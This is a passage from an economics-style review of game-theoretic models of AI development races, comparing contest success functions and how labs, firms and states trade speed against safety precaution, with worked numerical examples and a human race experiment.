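Economists mostly use two contest success functions, which Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared. In the ratio form, which comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, contestant 1 wins with probability

*x*₁^*m*/(*x*₁^*m* + *x*₂^*m*).

In the difference form, it wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*m*(*x*₁ − *x*₂))),

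where exp is the exponential function. This is a logistic curve, like the one in the moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues. In both forms, *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0 the contest is a coin toss, and at very high *m* the faster contestant almost always wins.

Under the ratio form, a lab at speed 0.8 has the same chance against a lab at 0.4 as a lab at 0.2 has against one at 0.1, because only the proportion matters. Under the difference form, a lab at 0.8 has the same chance against a lab at 0.7 as a lab at 0.2 has against one at 0.1. *New contest success functions* calls these properties scale invariance and translation invariance. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derived both formulas from general properties of this kind. *Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, also traces the ratio form to luck that multiplies a contestant's effort and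 the logistic form to luck that is added to effort, given suitable distributions.

The choice between the two forms matters most when a contestant makes no effort. Under the ratio form, luck multiplies effort, so an idle contestant always loses to a rival that makes any effort. If both are idle, each has an even chance of winning, and the smallest effort by one of them makes its win certain. Hirshleifer concluded that mutual restraint can never be an equilibrium under the ratio form, however small the prize. Under the difference form, a little effort against an idle rival improves the odds only a little, so both contestants may prefer to stay idle.

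Which formula suits an AI race therefore depends partly on what zero speed means. The ratio form fits if it means stopping all development, because a lab that stops has no chance against one that continues. The difference form fits better if it means the slowest and safest pace, because a lab working at that pace might still find the right idea before a hurried rival.

The ratio form does remove the jump from the linear example. Suppose *m* = 1, and keep the straight danger line and the surviving prize, with *q* = 0.2 and *D* = 100. When both contestants are at speed *x*, a tiny increase raises one contestant's chance of winning by 1/(4*x*) per unit of speed, which is worth *B*/(4*x*). It costs *qD*/2, or 10, per unit in expected damage. The two are equal at

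*x* = *B*/40,

so precaution falls steadily from 1 as the prize grows, to 0.5 at a prize of 20 and zero at 40. Each further step of speed adds less to the chance of winning than the last, which is the downward curve that a gradual cut requires.

Contestants in this version never take full precaution, but the risk can still be small. At a prize of 1, each goes at a speed of 0.025, and the probability of catastrophe is 0.5%.

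### Logistic luck leaves something close to a jump

Now replace the ratio form with the logistic one and leave everything else as it was. The logistic curve is steepest when the contestants are level, where extra speed adds *m*/4 per unit to the chance of winning. A contestant that starts to pull away from a fully careful rival therefore gains at most *mB*/4 per unit, and still pays *qD*/2. Full precaution by both is an equilibrium if the gain is no greater than the cost, which means

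*B* ≤ 2*qD*/*m*.

With *m* = 1 and *qD* = 20, the limit is 40. This matches the threshold in the linear example because the two curves are equally steep at a tie. Ewerhart gives the corresponding condition for a wider class of contests, in which the limit depends only on how steep the curve is at a tie.

Zero precaution requires a separate calculation. If the rival is already at full speed, a contestant can only be level or behind. While it is behind, each step of speed adds more to its chance of winning than the last, so its payoff curves upward and its best choice is one of the two corners. Going at full speed instead of taking full precaution raises its chance of winning from 1/(1 + exp(*m*)) to 1/2. The increase equals tanh(*m*/2)/2, where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, rises from 0 towards 1 as *m* grows. The added damage is again *qD*/2, so zero precaution by both is an equilibrium if

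*B* ≥ *qD*/tanh(*m*/2).

At *m* = 1, full speed raises the chance of winning from 26.9% to 50%, and the limit is about 43.3.

When the prize is between 40 and 43.3, no equilibrium exists in which both contestants settle on the same level of precaution. If the prize is 42 and both start at full precaution, one contestant does best to cut its precaution to 0.56 and take a modest lead. The other's best response is to overtake it by cutting to 0.11. The first contestant would have to give up nearly all its remaining precaution to get back in front, and it does slightly better by returning to full precaution. The other then has a reason to raise its precaution to 0.56, and the cycle starts again.

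Ewerhart finds the same pattern in contests with no limit on effort. A contestant matches each increase by its rival until more effort isn't worthwhile, then drops to zero. When neither can settle on one effort level, in equilibrium each chooses at random so that its rival can't exploit a predictable choice. Ewerhart and Sun (2018) prove in *Equilibrium in the symmetric Hirshleifer contest* that two equally motivated contestants have exactly one equilibrium, in which each chooses from a finite list of effort levels that includes zero.

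In the race with *m* = 1, the list has two entries. The table gives each contestant's random choice at three prizes.

| Prize | Chance of taking full precaution | Precaution the rest of the time | Average precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| *B* = 41 | 34% | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| *B* = 42 | 35% | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| *B* = 43 | 35% | 0.04 | 0.38 |

When the prize is just below 43.3, each contestant takes full precaution about a third of the time and almost none otherwise. Above that, each takes none. Logistic luck therefore replaces the single jump with a short, erratic decline followed by a smaller jump. An observer who could estimate the prize only to the nearest 10% would hardly be able to tell this from a single jump.

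More luck makes the change more abrupt in proportion to the prize, as the next table shows.

| Decisiveness | Full precaution up to | No precaution from |
|---|---|---|
| *m* = 0.5 | *B* = 80 | *B* = 81.7 |
| *m* = 1 | *B* = 40 | *B* = 43.3 |
| *m* = 2 | *B* = 20 | *B* = 26.3 |
| *m* = 4 | *B* = 10 | *B* = 20.7 |

When luck matters a great deal, even the largest possible lead stays within the nearly straight middle of the logistic curve, so the race closely resembles the linear example. Luck raises the prize at which contestants abandon precaution, but it doesn't make them abandon it gradually.

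### What happens as luck disappears?

At the other extreme, the faster contestant always wins. Economists call this an all-pay auction, because every bidder pays its bid and only the highest bidder gets the prize. *Difference-form contests and the robustness of all-pay auctions* (Che and Gale, 2000) connects it to noisier contests by solving a family of contests at every level of luck. Luck is evenly spread in these contests, as in the linear example, but its range need not be wider than the largest possible lead. As luck shrinks, the contestants' bids approach those in an all-pay auction. Ewerhart shows that expected payoffs also approach those in an all-pay auction under logistic luck.

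Speed acts as a contestant's bid in the race, and a higher bid raises the contestant's own expected damage. Suppose the prize is 5 and luck plays no part. Each contestant then chooses a speed at random between 0 and 0.5, with every speed equally likely. A speed of 0.3 wins 60% of the time, for an expected prize of 3, but it also adds 3 to the contestant's expected damage. Every other speed in the range breaks even too, so the contestant has no reason to prefer any one. Average precaution is 0.75.

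At larger prizes, contestants sometimes go at full speed, and from a prize of 20 they always do. Up to that point, their average precaution falls steadily, as 1 − *B*/20. But precaution would still jump about from one race to the next, even if nothing else changed.

With three or more contestants and very little luck, the contestants may also split into two groups. *The Power of Passivity in the Hirshleifer Contest Under Small Noise* (2025) proves that each contestant either stays completely idle or sometimes bids almost as much as the prize is worth to the contestant who values it second most. The split can occur even if all the contestants value the prize equally. The paper's model has no maximum bid, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a race in which nobody can take less than zero precaution.

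### Luck when a catastrophe destroys the prize

Emery-Xu and colleagues combine the payoffs of the 2013 model with logistic luck. Of two states, the one with the better performance (capability minus precaution) is more likely to win, but not certain to. In the basic version, only the winner's precaution affects the danger. As *m* grows without limit, the better performer always wins, and the model reproduces the 2013 results.

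Those results included complete recklessness when two teams knew that they were exactly equal. With some luck, equal states keep part of their precaution. Suppose both are at *s* and one makes a tiny cut of size ε. The cut raises its chance of winning by *m*ε/4. As in the 2013 model, winning instead of letting an equally careful rival win is worth *es*, where *e* is enmity, so the expected gain is *mes*ε/4. The state would have won half the time anyway, and the cut makes those victories less safe, at an expected cost of ε/2. The gain equals the cost at

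*s* = 2/(*me*),

and the states take full precaution if this is 1 or more. At full enmity (*e* = 1), the results are:

| Decisiveness | Chance that a lead of 0.1 wins | Precaution | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = 4 | 60% | 0.5 | 50% |
| *m* = 20 | 88% | 0.1 | 90% |
| *m* = 100 | over 99.9% | 0.02 | 98% |

Precaution shrinks smoothly as the race becomes more decisive, and it stays above zero as long as luck plays any part. But at *m* = 100, the chance of avoiding disaster is only 2%.

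As in the 2013 model, precaution falls further if a winner that takes none causes a disaster only with probability *q*. The formula becomes

*s* = 2/(*me*) − (1 − *q*)/*q*.

At full enmity, equal states then take no precaution if *q* is at most two thirds when *m* = 4, or at most 91% when *m* = 20. If *q* is 20%, as in the linear example, they take some precaution only when *m* is below 0.5. With *m* that low, a state that gave up all its precaution would have at most a 62% chance of beating an equally capable rival that kept all of its own.

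Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the logistic formula doesn't give diminishing returns to effort for a contestant that is behind. They reply that this is unlikely to affect states' behaviour because winning matters so much to them, and note that the United States spent more than 4% of its federal budget on its space agency from 1964 to 1966. The objection matters little in their model, because each cut in precaution also endangers the prize and so makes the next cut less attractive. It matters much more when the prize survives, because the near-jump remains without diminishing returns to smooth it.

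Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. In a simulation with high enmity, the race was most dangerous with public capabilities when *m* was above about 6. At lower *m*, it was most dangerous when each state knew only its own capability. Luck makes two states that know they are close less inclined to cut precaution, because a small cut no longer settles the race. A weak state that doesn't know its rival's capability has less reason to change its behaviour.

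The decisiveness of a real race is hard to judge. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it is low when researchers are searching through many possible approaches, and high when they are developing a further version of an existing technology. Their main historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results openly. By 1942 the uncertainty was much smaller, and the American government was spending far more on development and, in their account, relatively less on safety. But the United States had entered the war in December 1941, which also raised the value of winning the race, so the example doesn't show how much of the change in spending came from the reduced uncertainty.

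### When the loser can also cause a disaster

A losing project may have run dangerous tests before the race ended. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let overall safety be a weighted average of the two states' precaution, where *w* is the winner's weight, from 0.5 to 1. For two states that know they are equal, the earlier derivation becomes

*s* = 2(*w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *e*))/(*me*).

At full enmity and *m* = 4, precaution falls from 0.5 when only the winner matters to 0.25 when both states matter equally, as it did for the two teams in the 2013 model.

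The effect is smaller when enmity is lower, because each state still values a safe victory by the other. If *e* is 0.5 and *m* is 8, precaution falls from 0.5 to 0.375. Precaution changes smoothly with *w* in both cases, so sharing the danger more evenly makes the race riskier without creating a jump.

When each state knows only its own capability and enmity is less than full, weak states also become more careful, since their precaution now matters even if they lose. Moderately capable states, which are more likely to win, then take the greatest risks. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulations at *m* = 5 and *m* = 10, the probability of disaster rose steadily with the loser's weight, whatever the states knew about each other. Even fairly low enmity could bring the danger close to its maximum if capabilities were public, the race was decisive, and both states' precaution mattered about equally.

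### Contestants who disagree about the danger

So far, the contestants have agreed on the worst-case risk. Suppose instead that many contestants race in pairs under the rules of the linear example, and that their estimates of *q* are spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.3. Each one drops all precaution when the prize passes its own threshold, *qD*/*a*, which is 200 times its estimate of *q*. The thresholds therefore range from 20 to 60.

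| Prize | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share taking no precaution | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |

The industry's average precaution falls steadily, although each contestant's precaution jumps. The danger in the linear example is proportional to average speed, so the expected danger rises steadily. At a prize between 20 and 60, an accident that raised every estimate of *q* by one percentage point would send 5% of the contestants back to full precaution.

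The contestants that race are those with the lowest estimates of the danger. At a prize of 40, their average estimate is 0.15, compared with 0.2 for all contestants. They also win more often. If pairs form at random, a contestant from the more optimistic half wins five races in eight. If the true risk is near the average estimate, the contestant that wins the technology is therefore more likely to have underestimated the risk.

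How smooth the decline looks depends on the number of contestants and how their opinions differ. If half of them believed that *q* was 0.1 and the other half 0.3, the decline would come in two large jumps, at prizes of 20 and 60. In a race between two labs, the share taking no precaution can only be zero, half or all. Real disagreement is much wider. Gan mentions estimates from 5% to 75%, which would put the thresholds anywhere from 10 to 150 with the same *D* and *a*.

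Disagreement and logistic luck together can even make a single contestant cut its precaution gradually as the prize grows. If, in the logistic race with *m* = 1, contestant 1 still estimates *q* at 0.2 but contestant 2 estimates it at 0.26, contestant 2 has no reason to take less than full precaution at any prize up to 52, whatever its rival does. Contestant 1 no longer has to worry about being overtaken, so it speeds up only until the next step would add more to its expected damage than to its expected prize. Its precaution is 0.56 at a prize of 42, 0.31 at 45 and 0.04 at 50, and reaches zero at about 51.

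Contestant 2, the pessimist, stays at full precaution until the prize reaches about 56 and then drops all of it. It jumps because its rival is already at full speed, which puts it on the part of the logistic curve where each step of speed helps more than the last. The optimist reduces its precaution smoothly, though it faces the same kind of luck.

Hirshleifer gives an example of such a one-sided contest, in which one contestant values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first spends about 66 and wins 93% of the time, while the second spends nothing and wins the other 7%. If their valuations were nearly equal, both would choose how much to spend at random.

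Contestants may also differ in how much they would mind a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues conjecture that democracies would mind it more than autocracies. In their model, a state that minds a disaster more takes less precaution when racing a reckless rival than when racing one that shares its concern. The reckless rival's victory is more likely to end in disaster, so preventing it matters more to the state. In the linear example, a rival's recklessness has no such effect, because neither contestant's best choice depends on what the other does.

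A single contestant that is unsure about the danger still jumps. Suppose it thinks *q* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. In the linear example, its expected damage is proportional to *q*, so it acts as if it knew *q* was 0.2, and its threshold is 40. A contestant that thought *q* was equally likely to be 0 or 0.4 would be more uncertain but would have the same threshold, because the average is still 0.2.

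If the contestant is also unsure how bad a catastrophe would be, its threshold depends on the average of the product *qD*. Suppose it thinks there is an equal chance that *q* is 0.1 and *D* is 50, or that *q* is 0.3 and *D* is 150. The averages of *q* and *D* are still 0.2 and 100, but the expected damage when nobody takes precaution is 25 instead of 20, because the catastrophe is worse in the case where it is more likely. The threshold rises from 40 to 50, and the contestant still drops all its precaution there at once.

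## Do models that unfold over time also predict all-or-nothing racing?

In most of the models so far, each contestant chooses its precaution once. Real developers can speed up, slow down or stop at any time, and they can react to their rivals. Several economists have therefore modelled the race as it unfolds. Their models usually represent danger as a hazard, the risk per unit of time. A hazard of 12% a year means about a 1% chance of catastrophe in each month that it lasts.

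Zero precaution is harder to define in a model that unfolds over time. A firm that develops at full speed for two years and then stops takes no precaution on any day before it stops, but it runs much less risk than a firm that never stops. Precaution can therefore be all-or-nothing on each day and still fall gradually when measured over the whole race.

### Racing, pacing and pausing

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms choose any speed from 0 to 1 at every moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. Safety research advances at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1, which the firms can't influence. There is no danger until the more capable firm passes the safety threshold, the highest capability that safety research can handle. After that, both firms risk losing all their future profits.

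Racing means moving at speed 1. A firm that races raises its own profit by α a year and lowers its rival's by β, so if both race, each firm's profit grows by α − β a year. Pacing means moving along the safety threshold at speed *g*. If both pace, each firm's profit grows by only *g*(α − β) a year, but there is no risk of catastrophe.

Suppose α is 20% a year, β is 10%, safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, and the firms discount future profits at 30% a year. These values match an example in Fudenberg and Koh if one unit of their time is a decade. If both firms pace forever, profits grow at 5% a year, and the future is worth 1/(0.30 − 0.05), or 4 years of today's profit. If both race forever at a constant hazard of 9% a year, profits grow at 10% a year, but the chance that a disaster has already ended them works like extra discounting. The future is then worth 1/(0.30 − 0.10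 + 0.09), or 3.45 years of today's profit.

In general, joint racing beats joint pacing when

λ_eff < (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the extra growth that both firms get from racing, which is 5% a year in the example. The effective hazard, λ_eff, is the constant hazard that would make racing as valuable as it is under the actual hazard, which rises during the race. When λ_eff is below 5%, pacing can't last. Either firm could race alone and be sure of at least the joint-racing payoff, because its rival can never overtake it.

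Racing by both firms remains an equilibrium until the hazard reaches a higher limit, (1 − *g*)α, or 10% a year. A firm whose rival will race regardless compares the hazard with the growth in its own profit, because slowing down wouldn't stop the rival from reducing that profit. Above 10%, a leading firm gains by slowing to the safe pace for a while even if its rival never slows. Between 5% and 10%, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

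At a hazard of 9%, the outcome depends on whether the leading firm trusts its rival to pace too. Suppose one firm is on the safety threshold and a year of racing ahead of its rival. If it races, its future is worth 3.45 years of profit. If it paces until the rival catches up and both then race, its future is worth 3.40 years. If the rival would join it in pacing, the same slowdown would be worth 3.70 years.

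We can compare this with the linear example by holding the hazard at 9% and increasing the reward for racing, α. When α is below 18% a year, only pacing is an equilibrium. From 18% to 28%, pacing and racing both are, and above 28% only racing is. Precaution drops from one half to zero with no intermediate levels, and where this happens between 18% and 28% depends on the firms' expectations.

The extremes again come from linearity. Away from the safety threshold, each extra bit of speed adds as much to a firm's growth, its lead and its distance from safety as the last bit did, so its best speed at any moment is 0 or 1. The threshold is the exception, because extra speed adds no danger just below it but does just above it. A firm that wants to stay at the threshold would speed up whenever it fell below and stop whenever it went above, much as a heater that is either on or off can hold a room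 at 20 degrees. The only steady speed that keeps the firm at the threshold is *g*.

Pacing is therefore a middle speed set by the progress of safety research. A slightly larger reward for racing either leaves that speed unchanged or ends pacing, so firms don't respond gradually to the prize. Even past the threshold, two evenly matched firms either pause or race at full speed. With a constant 9% hazard, they pause if safety research will catch up within about 15 months and otherwise race forever.

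In the model, speed has no direct cost. If each increase in speed cost more than the last, for example through overtime or wasted experiments, firms might choose intermediate speeds away from the threshold too, as they did in the optimal-control problem with a squared penalty.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that deploy each new model after a fixed lag and can't see each other's undeployed models. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival responds. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, firms can sustain pacing with a lag of up to about six years when the hazard is 9%, but only up to ten and a half months when it is 6%. Pacing is easier with a more dangerous technology because a firm that cheats would share in the disaster. Faster safety research and more patient firms also make pacing easier to sustain.

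### Racing flat out and then stopping

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), published two months earlier, two firms choose only when to stop. Each develops at full speed until then and can't restart afterward. The hazard depends on how far the leading firm has advanced, and it disappears once both have stopped, because in this model the danger comes from developing the technology rather than using it.

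Another year of development would raise a firm's profit by some percentage for as long as the industry survives, but it would also carry some risk of losing everything. The firm continues while the percentage gain is larger than the risk and stops when the two are equal.

The next table assumes that each further year of development raises a firm's own profit by a constant percentage. In the second row, the hazard starts at 5% a year and doubles every two years of development.

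| Gain in own profit per year | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms stop, if the hazard doubles every two years | at once | after 2 years | after 4 years | after 6 years |
| Probability of disaster by then | 0% | 13% | 35% | 64% |
| Both firms stop, if the hazard stays at 15% | at once | at once | never | never |

The length of the race increases smoothly with the reward when the hazard is rising, but with a constant hazard the firms either stop immediately or race until disaster strikes, because if one year of development is worth the risk, so is every later year. All the firms in the table move at full speed until they stop, so they can't be told apart by speed alone.

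Firms in these models also race for too long. If each year of development costs the rival 10% of its profit, two firms with a gain of 20% would do best together by stopping after two years, when the hazard reaches 10%. Instead they stop after four, which raises the probability of disaster from 13% to 35%. Neither stops after two years, because the other would carry on and take the profit of the firm that stopped. After four years, a firm can stop safely, because its rival will see it stop and no longer has a reason to continue. In versions where a rival's progress makes a firm's own progress more rewarding, the race can end somewhat earlier, but never before the point at which a monopolist would stop.

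### When firms cannot see or trust each other

This restraint depends on each firm seeing immediately when the other stops and knowing that the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh relax both assumptions for a technology with a constant hazard larger than the gain from continuing. Both firms would stop immediately if they could observe each other perfectly.

Suppose the hazard is 25% a year, a year of development raises a firm's own profit by 20% and lowers its rival's by 15%, and the firms discount the future at 10%. If both stop now, each gets the equivalent of 10 years of current profit. If both race until disaster, each gets 3.3. A firm that stops while its rival races until disaster gets only 2, because its profit shrinks and it still faces the hazard.

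If news that a firm has stopped takes ten years or more to arrive on average, racing forever is an equilibrium even between firms that trust each other completely. If the news takes two years on average, a firm that stops first gets 6 if its rival will stop on hearing of it, and 2 if the rival will never stop. Racing forever gives the firm 3.3, so stopping first is better only if it thinks the rival is at least one-third likely to follow. If the firms trust each other less than that, both race until disaster in every equilibrium, although each would have been three times as well off if both had stopped.

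The danger falls quickly as trust rises. If each firm believes the other is 80% likely to be rational, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most 1.6%.

The thresholds vary widely with the hazard. In Fudenberg and Koh's own example, with a hazard of 100% per unit of time and the same delay in the news, firms race until disaster only if they think a rival is less than about 9% likely to be rational. Between 9% and 17%, stopping immediately and racing until disaster are both equilibria. Faster news doesn't always help in this middle range. It makes stopping first more attractive, but it also makes it less risky to keep racing until the rival has provably stopped, which can destroy an agreement to stop together.

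A different change to the model, in which the hazard persists after development ends, reverses the effect of danger. The hazard might persist if the firms kept using what they had built. In that case, stopping only prevents the hazard from growing. The firms stop when the proportional gain equals the growth in the hazard divided by the sum of the discount rate and the hazard, so they never stop if the hazard is constant, even if it is severe.

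With the rising hazard from the table, a gain of 20% and a discount rate of 10%, the race lasts 2.9 years. Adding an unavoidable hazard of 10% a year throughout lengthens it to 4.9 years, because firms that already expect a short future have less to protect. In the case where stopping ended the danger, the same addition would have shortened the race from four years to two. In the linear example, danger that contestants couldn't affect made no difference.

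### Does the shared loss cancel out?

Tan reaches a bleaker conclusion about large catastrophes. In Tan's model, two players work towards AGI, and each chooses when to deploy it. The first to deploy pays a fixed cost and, if the system is safe, wins the prize. More research time makes the system more likely to be safe. If it is unsafe, both players lose *D*.

Suppose the prize is 20, deployment costs 8, the system is 80% likely to be safe, *D* is 100, and the loser gets no share of the prize. The player that deploys expects 16 from the prize, pays 8 and expects to lose 20 in a catastrophe, for a total of −12. Its rival expects −20. Leading is 8 better than following whatever the size of *D*, because both players face the same expected loss from a catastrophe. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

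The players therefore deploy as soon as the chance of safety multiplied by the prize reaches the cost of deployment. If the cost is 8, they deploy at an 80% chance of safety for a prize of 10, 40% for a prize of 20, and 20% for a prize of 40. A larger prize shortens the research gradually, so even this model doesn't produce a jump to zero precaution. For a prize of 20, the two players' combined expected payoff from deployment is negative until the system is about 95% likely to be safe.

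Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes for which players deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. At an 80% chance of safety, the region runs from 10 to 35 when *D* is 100, and from 10 to 60 when *D* is 200. The region widens with the danger, as Tan says, but only its upper end moves. A worse catastrophe raises the prize that would justify deployment but doesn't change the lowest prize at which players deploy.

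The cancellation depends on comparing two outcomes in which somebody deploys now. The next table adds two other outcomes, with the same prize of 20. In the last row, the rival deploys later, after further research has halved the risk to 10%.

| What happens | *D* = 50 | *D* = 100 | *D* = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player deploys now | −2 | −12 | −32 |
| Rival deploys now | −10 | −20 | −40 |
| Nobody ever deploys | 0 | 0 | 0 |
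| Rival deploys at half the risk | −5 | −10 | −20 |

The gap between the first two rows is always 8. But a player that expects its rival to hold back should compare deploying with the third row, and that comparison depends on *D*. If the risk stayed at 20%, two players that trusted each other would both wait, since deploying would lower a player's payoff from 0 to −12. The RAND model includes the case in which both countries hold back, so a large shared loss can sustain mutual caution in that model. Tan attributes the difference to timing, because the RAND countries choose before the race begins, whereas Tan's players are already racing and assume the rival will continue.

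Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons supports the idea that the rival's expected behaviour is what matters. In a nuclear standoff, Tan assumes that a side that waits survives, with a payoff of zero. The value of victory needed to justify a first strike then rises with *D*, with the same formula as the upper end of the suicide region. Tan also expects a leader to go back to weighing *D* if it can verify that its rival is far from being able to deploy.

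The last row of the table shows that timing matters too. When *D* is 100 or more, a player would rather lose the race at half the risk than win it now. But it can't easily count on both players waiting, because deploying will still be better than following when the later date arrives. Each player will therefore want to deploy slightly before the other, and then slightly before that. If players can deploy at any moment and eventually expect to profit from it, this reasoning can bring deployment back to the date at which leading and following are equally good. This is the best case for Tan's result, and it requires a rival that can deploy almost immediately with a system about equally safe.

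*D* matters again if the systems aren't equally safe. Tan shows that a player who trusts its own system more than its rival's has an extra incentive to deploy first, equal to *D* times the difference between the two systems' chances of being safe. If the player puts its own system's chance at 85% and the rival's at 80%, a *D* of 100 adds 5 to the advantage of leading. Conversely, a player who rated its own system at 80% and the rival's at 90% would do 2 better by letting the rival win.

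Tan infers that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would not slow the race if it only raised the players' estimates of *D*. But it might well also change their estimates of how likely their systems are to be safe, which does affect the result. If the players in the example came to think their systems were only 30% likely to be safe, the expected prize would be 6, less than the cost of deployment, and they would wait for more research.

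In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm that waits can escape the loss, so the loss doesn't cancel out of its decision. Two firms each decide whether to deploy at once or to test first and perhaps deploy in a second period. Suppose there is a 20% chance that their technologies share a dangerous flaw, which testing would be certain to find. A safe product earns 1 per period for the whole market, and an unsafe one costs 5 in liability, split between the firms if both deploy. A firm that deploys at once then expects to lose 0.2 in the first period if it deploys alone, or 0.1 if both do, but it gets a larger market share later than if it had waited. If a firm that deploys early alone keeps 80% of the market, the extra share is worth 0.24, and both firms deploy without testing. At 60% it is worth 0.08, and both wait. At 70% it is worth 0.16, so a firm deploys early only if it expects its rival to,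 and there are two equilibria, as in the middle range of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. When tests are poor, a higher risk can instead make the firms wait too long.

### Labs that choose one pace for the whole race

Gan's three labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on capability research, then keep that share constant throughout the takeoff period. Their incentive to hold back is the value of a month, *V*, which is the cumulative hazard that another month of delay would avoid. Gan calculates it by increasing the research share slightly and dividing the hazard this adds by the months it saves.

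If labs learned nothing about safety in the meantime, *V* would be negative at every research share, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down.

A racing lab accepts another month of delay if *V* is at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* the monthly discount rate, κ the advantage that a month's head start gives in the contest, and π the winner's prize as a share of everything the labs stand to gain. With Gan's values, this hurdle is about 8.3% a month, of which *Nr* makes up 0.75%.

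For the labs to respond gradually, *V* must rise as they do more research. In that case, a slightly larger prize raises the hurdle slightly, and the labs settle at a slightly higher share. If *V* falls with research, the share at which it meets the hurdle is worse for a lab than the shares around it, so the lab chooses a share at or near one end of the range.

Gan's calibration sets κ so that racing labs spend half their computing power on research. This fails when the full-speed takeoff takes less than about 13 months, because *V* is then already falling at a research share of one half, as in the nine-month case described earlier. The same problem arises if more than about 79% of the hazard comes from having a system in use rather than from training a stronger one.

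The calibration also fails when the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, for a different reason. *V* at a research share of one half is then less than 0.75% a month, so labs would go past that share even without a contest for the prize. At a probability of 10%, *V* is 0.63%. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5 to 10%, all below that threshold. An interior solution at some higher share is still possible with these probabilities, but they don't fit the race that Gan describes.

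It may be more natural to keep κ at its original value, since the length of the takeoff needn't change how customers reward a head start. Gan's results are then:

| Full-speed takeoff | 9 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of computing power spent on research | 95% | 95% | 50% | 37% | 33% |
| Probability of catastrophe | 77% | 79% | 75% | 70% | 66% |

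The labs hold back when the takeoff is slower and race at the maximum when it is faster. Forecasts of the takeoff's length vary more than enough to include both cases. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this period, which Gan quotes, range from 9 to 18 months.

Keeping the share constant is a strong restriction. Three quarters of the danger in a full-speed takeoff falls in its last three months, so a lab that could change course might race through the early stages and slow down near the end. It might also slow down when a rival did, or speed up in retaliation. Gan acknowledges that such strategies could change the speed of the race. The restriction also rules out the kind of agreement that keeps firms pacing themselves in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm stays at the safe speed because the other would otherwise start racing.

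### What carries over from the static models

In the static example, contestants cut their precaution gradually if a catastrophe would also destroy the prize. A disaster destroys all future profits in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* too, but the firms there still choose extremes because each decision covers only a short time. A contestant that chose its precaution once for the whole race could put much of the prize at risk, but a firm that chooses its speed for one day hardly changes its lead or its chance of survival. The last bit of speed that day is therefore worth nearly as much as the first, as in the linear example. Gan's labs can choose intermediate levels partly because each makes one decision for the entire takeoff.

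The shape of the danger still determines whether the race as a whole responds gradually. In *Racing to Ruin*, a hazard that rises with capability plays the same role as a steepening danger curve in the static models, and a constant hazard corresponds to a straight one. Gan's requirement that *V* rise with research is the second-order condition from those models, measured in months rather than units of speed.

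Trust is no longer irrelevant in models that unfold over time. In the linear example, a single prize value separated full precaution from none. When firms can respond to each other over time, that threshold can widen into a range. In the pacing example, if a firm's gain from racing is between 18% and 28% a year, whether the two firms race also depends on what each expects of the other.

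## Do experiments and AI developers show all-or-nothing behaviour?

Whether precaution drops straight to zero or shrinks gradually depends on assumptions that can't be checked with theory alone. Researchers have tested people and AI systems in a simple race game, and AI companies have published rules for what they will do if a rival is less careful.

### A race between pairs of people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played online in pairs as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also immediately earned 2.4 points against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, while Safe earned 1 and 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance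 of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was a maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, and each pair faced only one of these. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20% risk of a setback.

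Each round offered only two options, but players could take partial precaution by mixing them across rounds. The table shows what players would earn on average with some of these mixtures in a race of nine rounds, the expected length.

| Rival and strategy | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival always Safe: always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Rival always Safe: Unsafe once | 109 | 103 | 99 |
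| Rival always Safe: always Unsafe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Rival always Unsafe: Unsafe in all rounds but one | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Rival always Unsafe: always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

In the race of Han and colleagues, a player facing a careful rival wins the whole prize at little risk by choosing Unsafe in a single round. The rival can respond by choosing Unsafe in two rounds, and so on. At a maximum risk of 10% or 60%, this escalation can end with both players always choosing Unsafe. At 90%, a player with a reckless rival does better by losing on purpose, because only the winner can suffer a setback.

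Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated the game with an evolutionary model, in which players copy others who earn more. *Humans Are More Diverse* reconstructed the model and reports that, when copying strongly favours higher earners, it predicts Unsafe play in 99% of choices at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. At the same risk levels, people in the experiment chose Unsafe 64%, 56% and 56% of the time.

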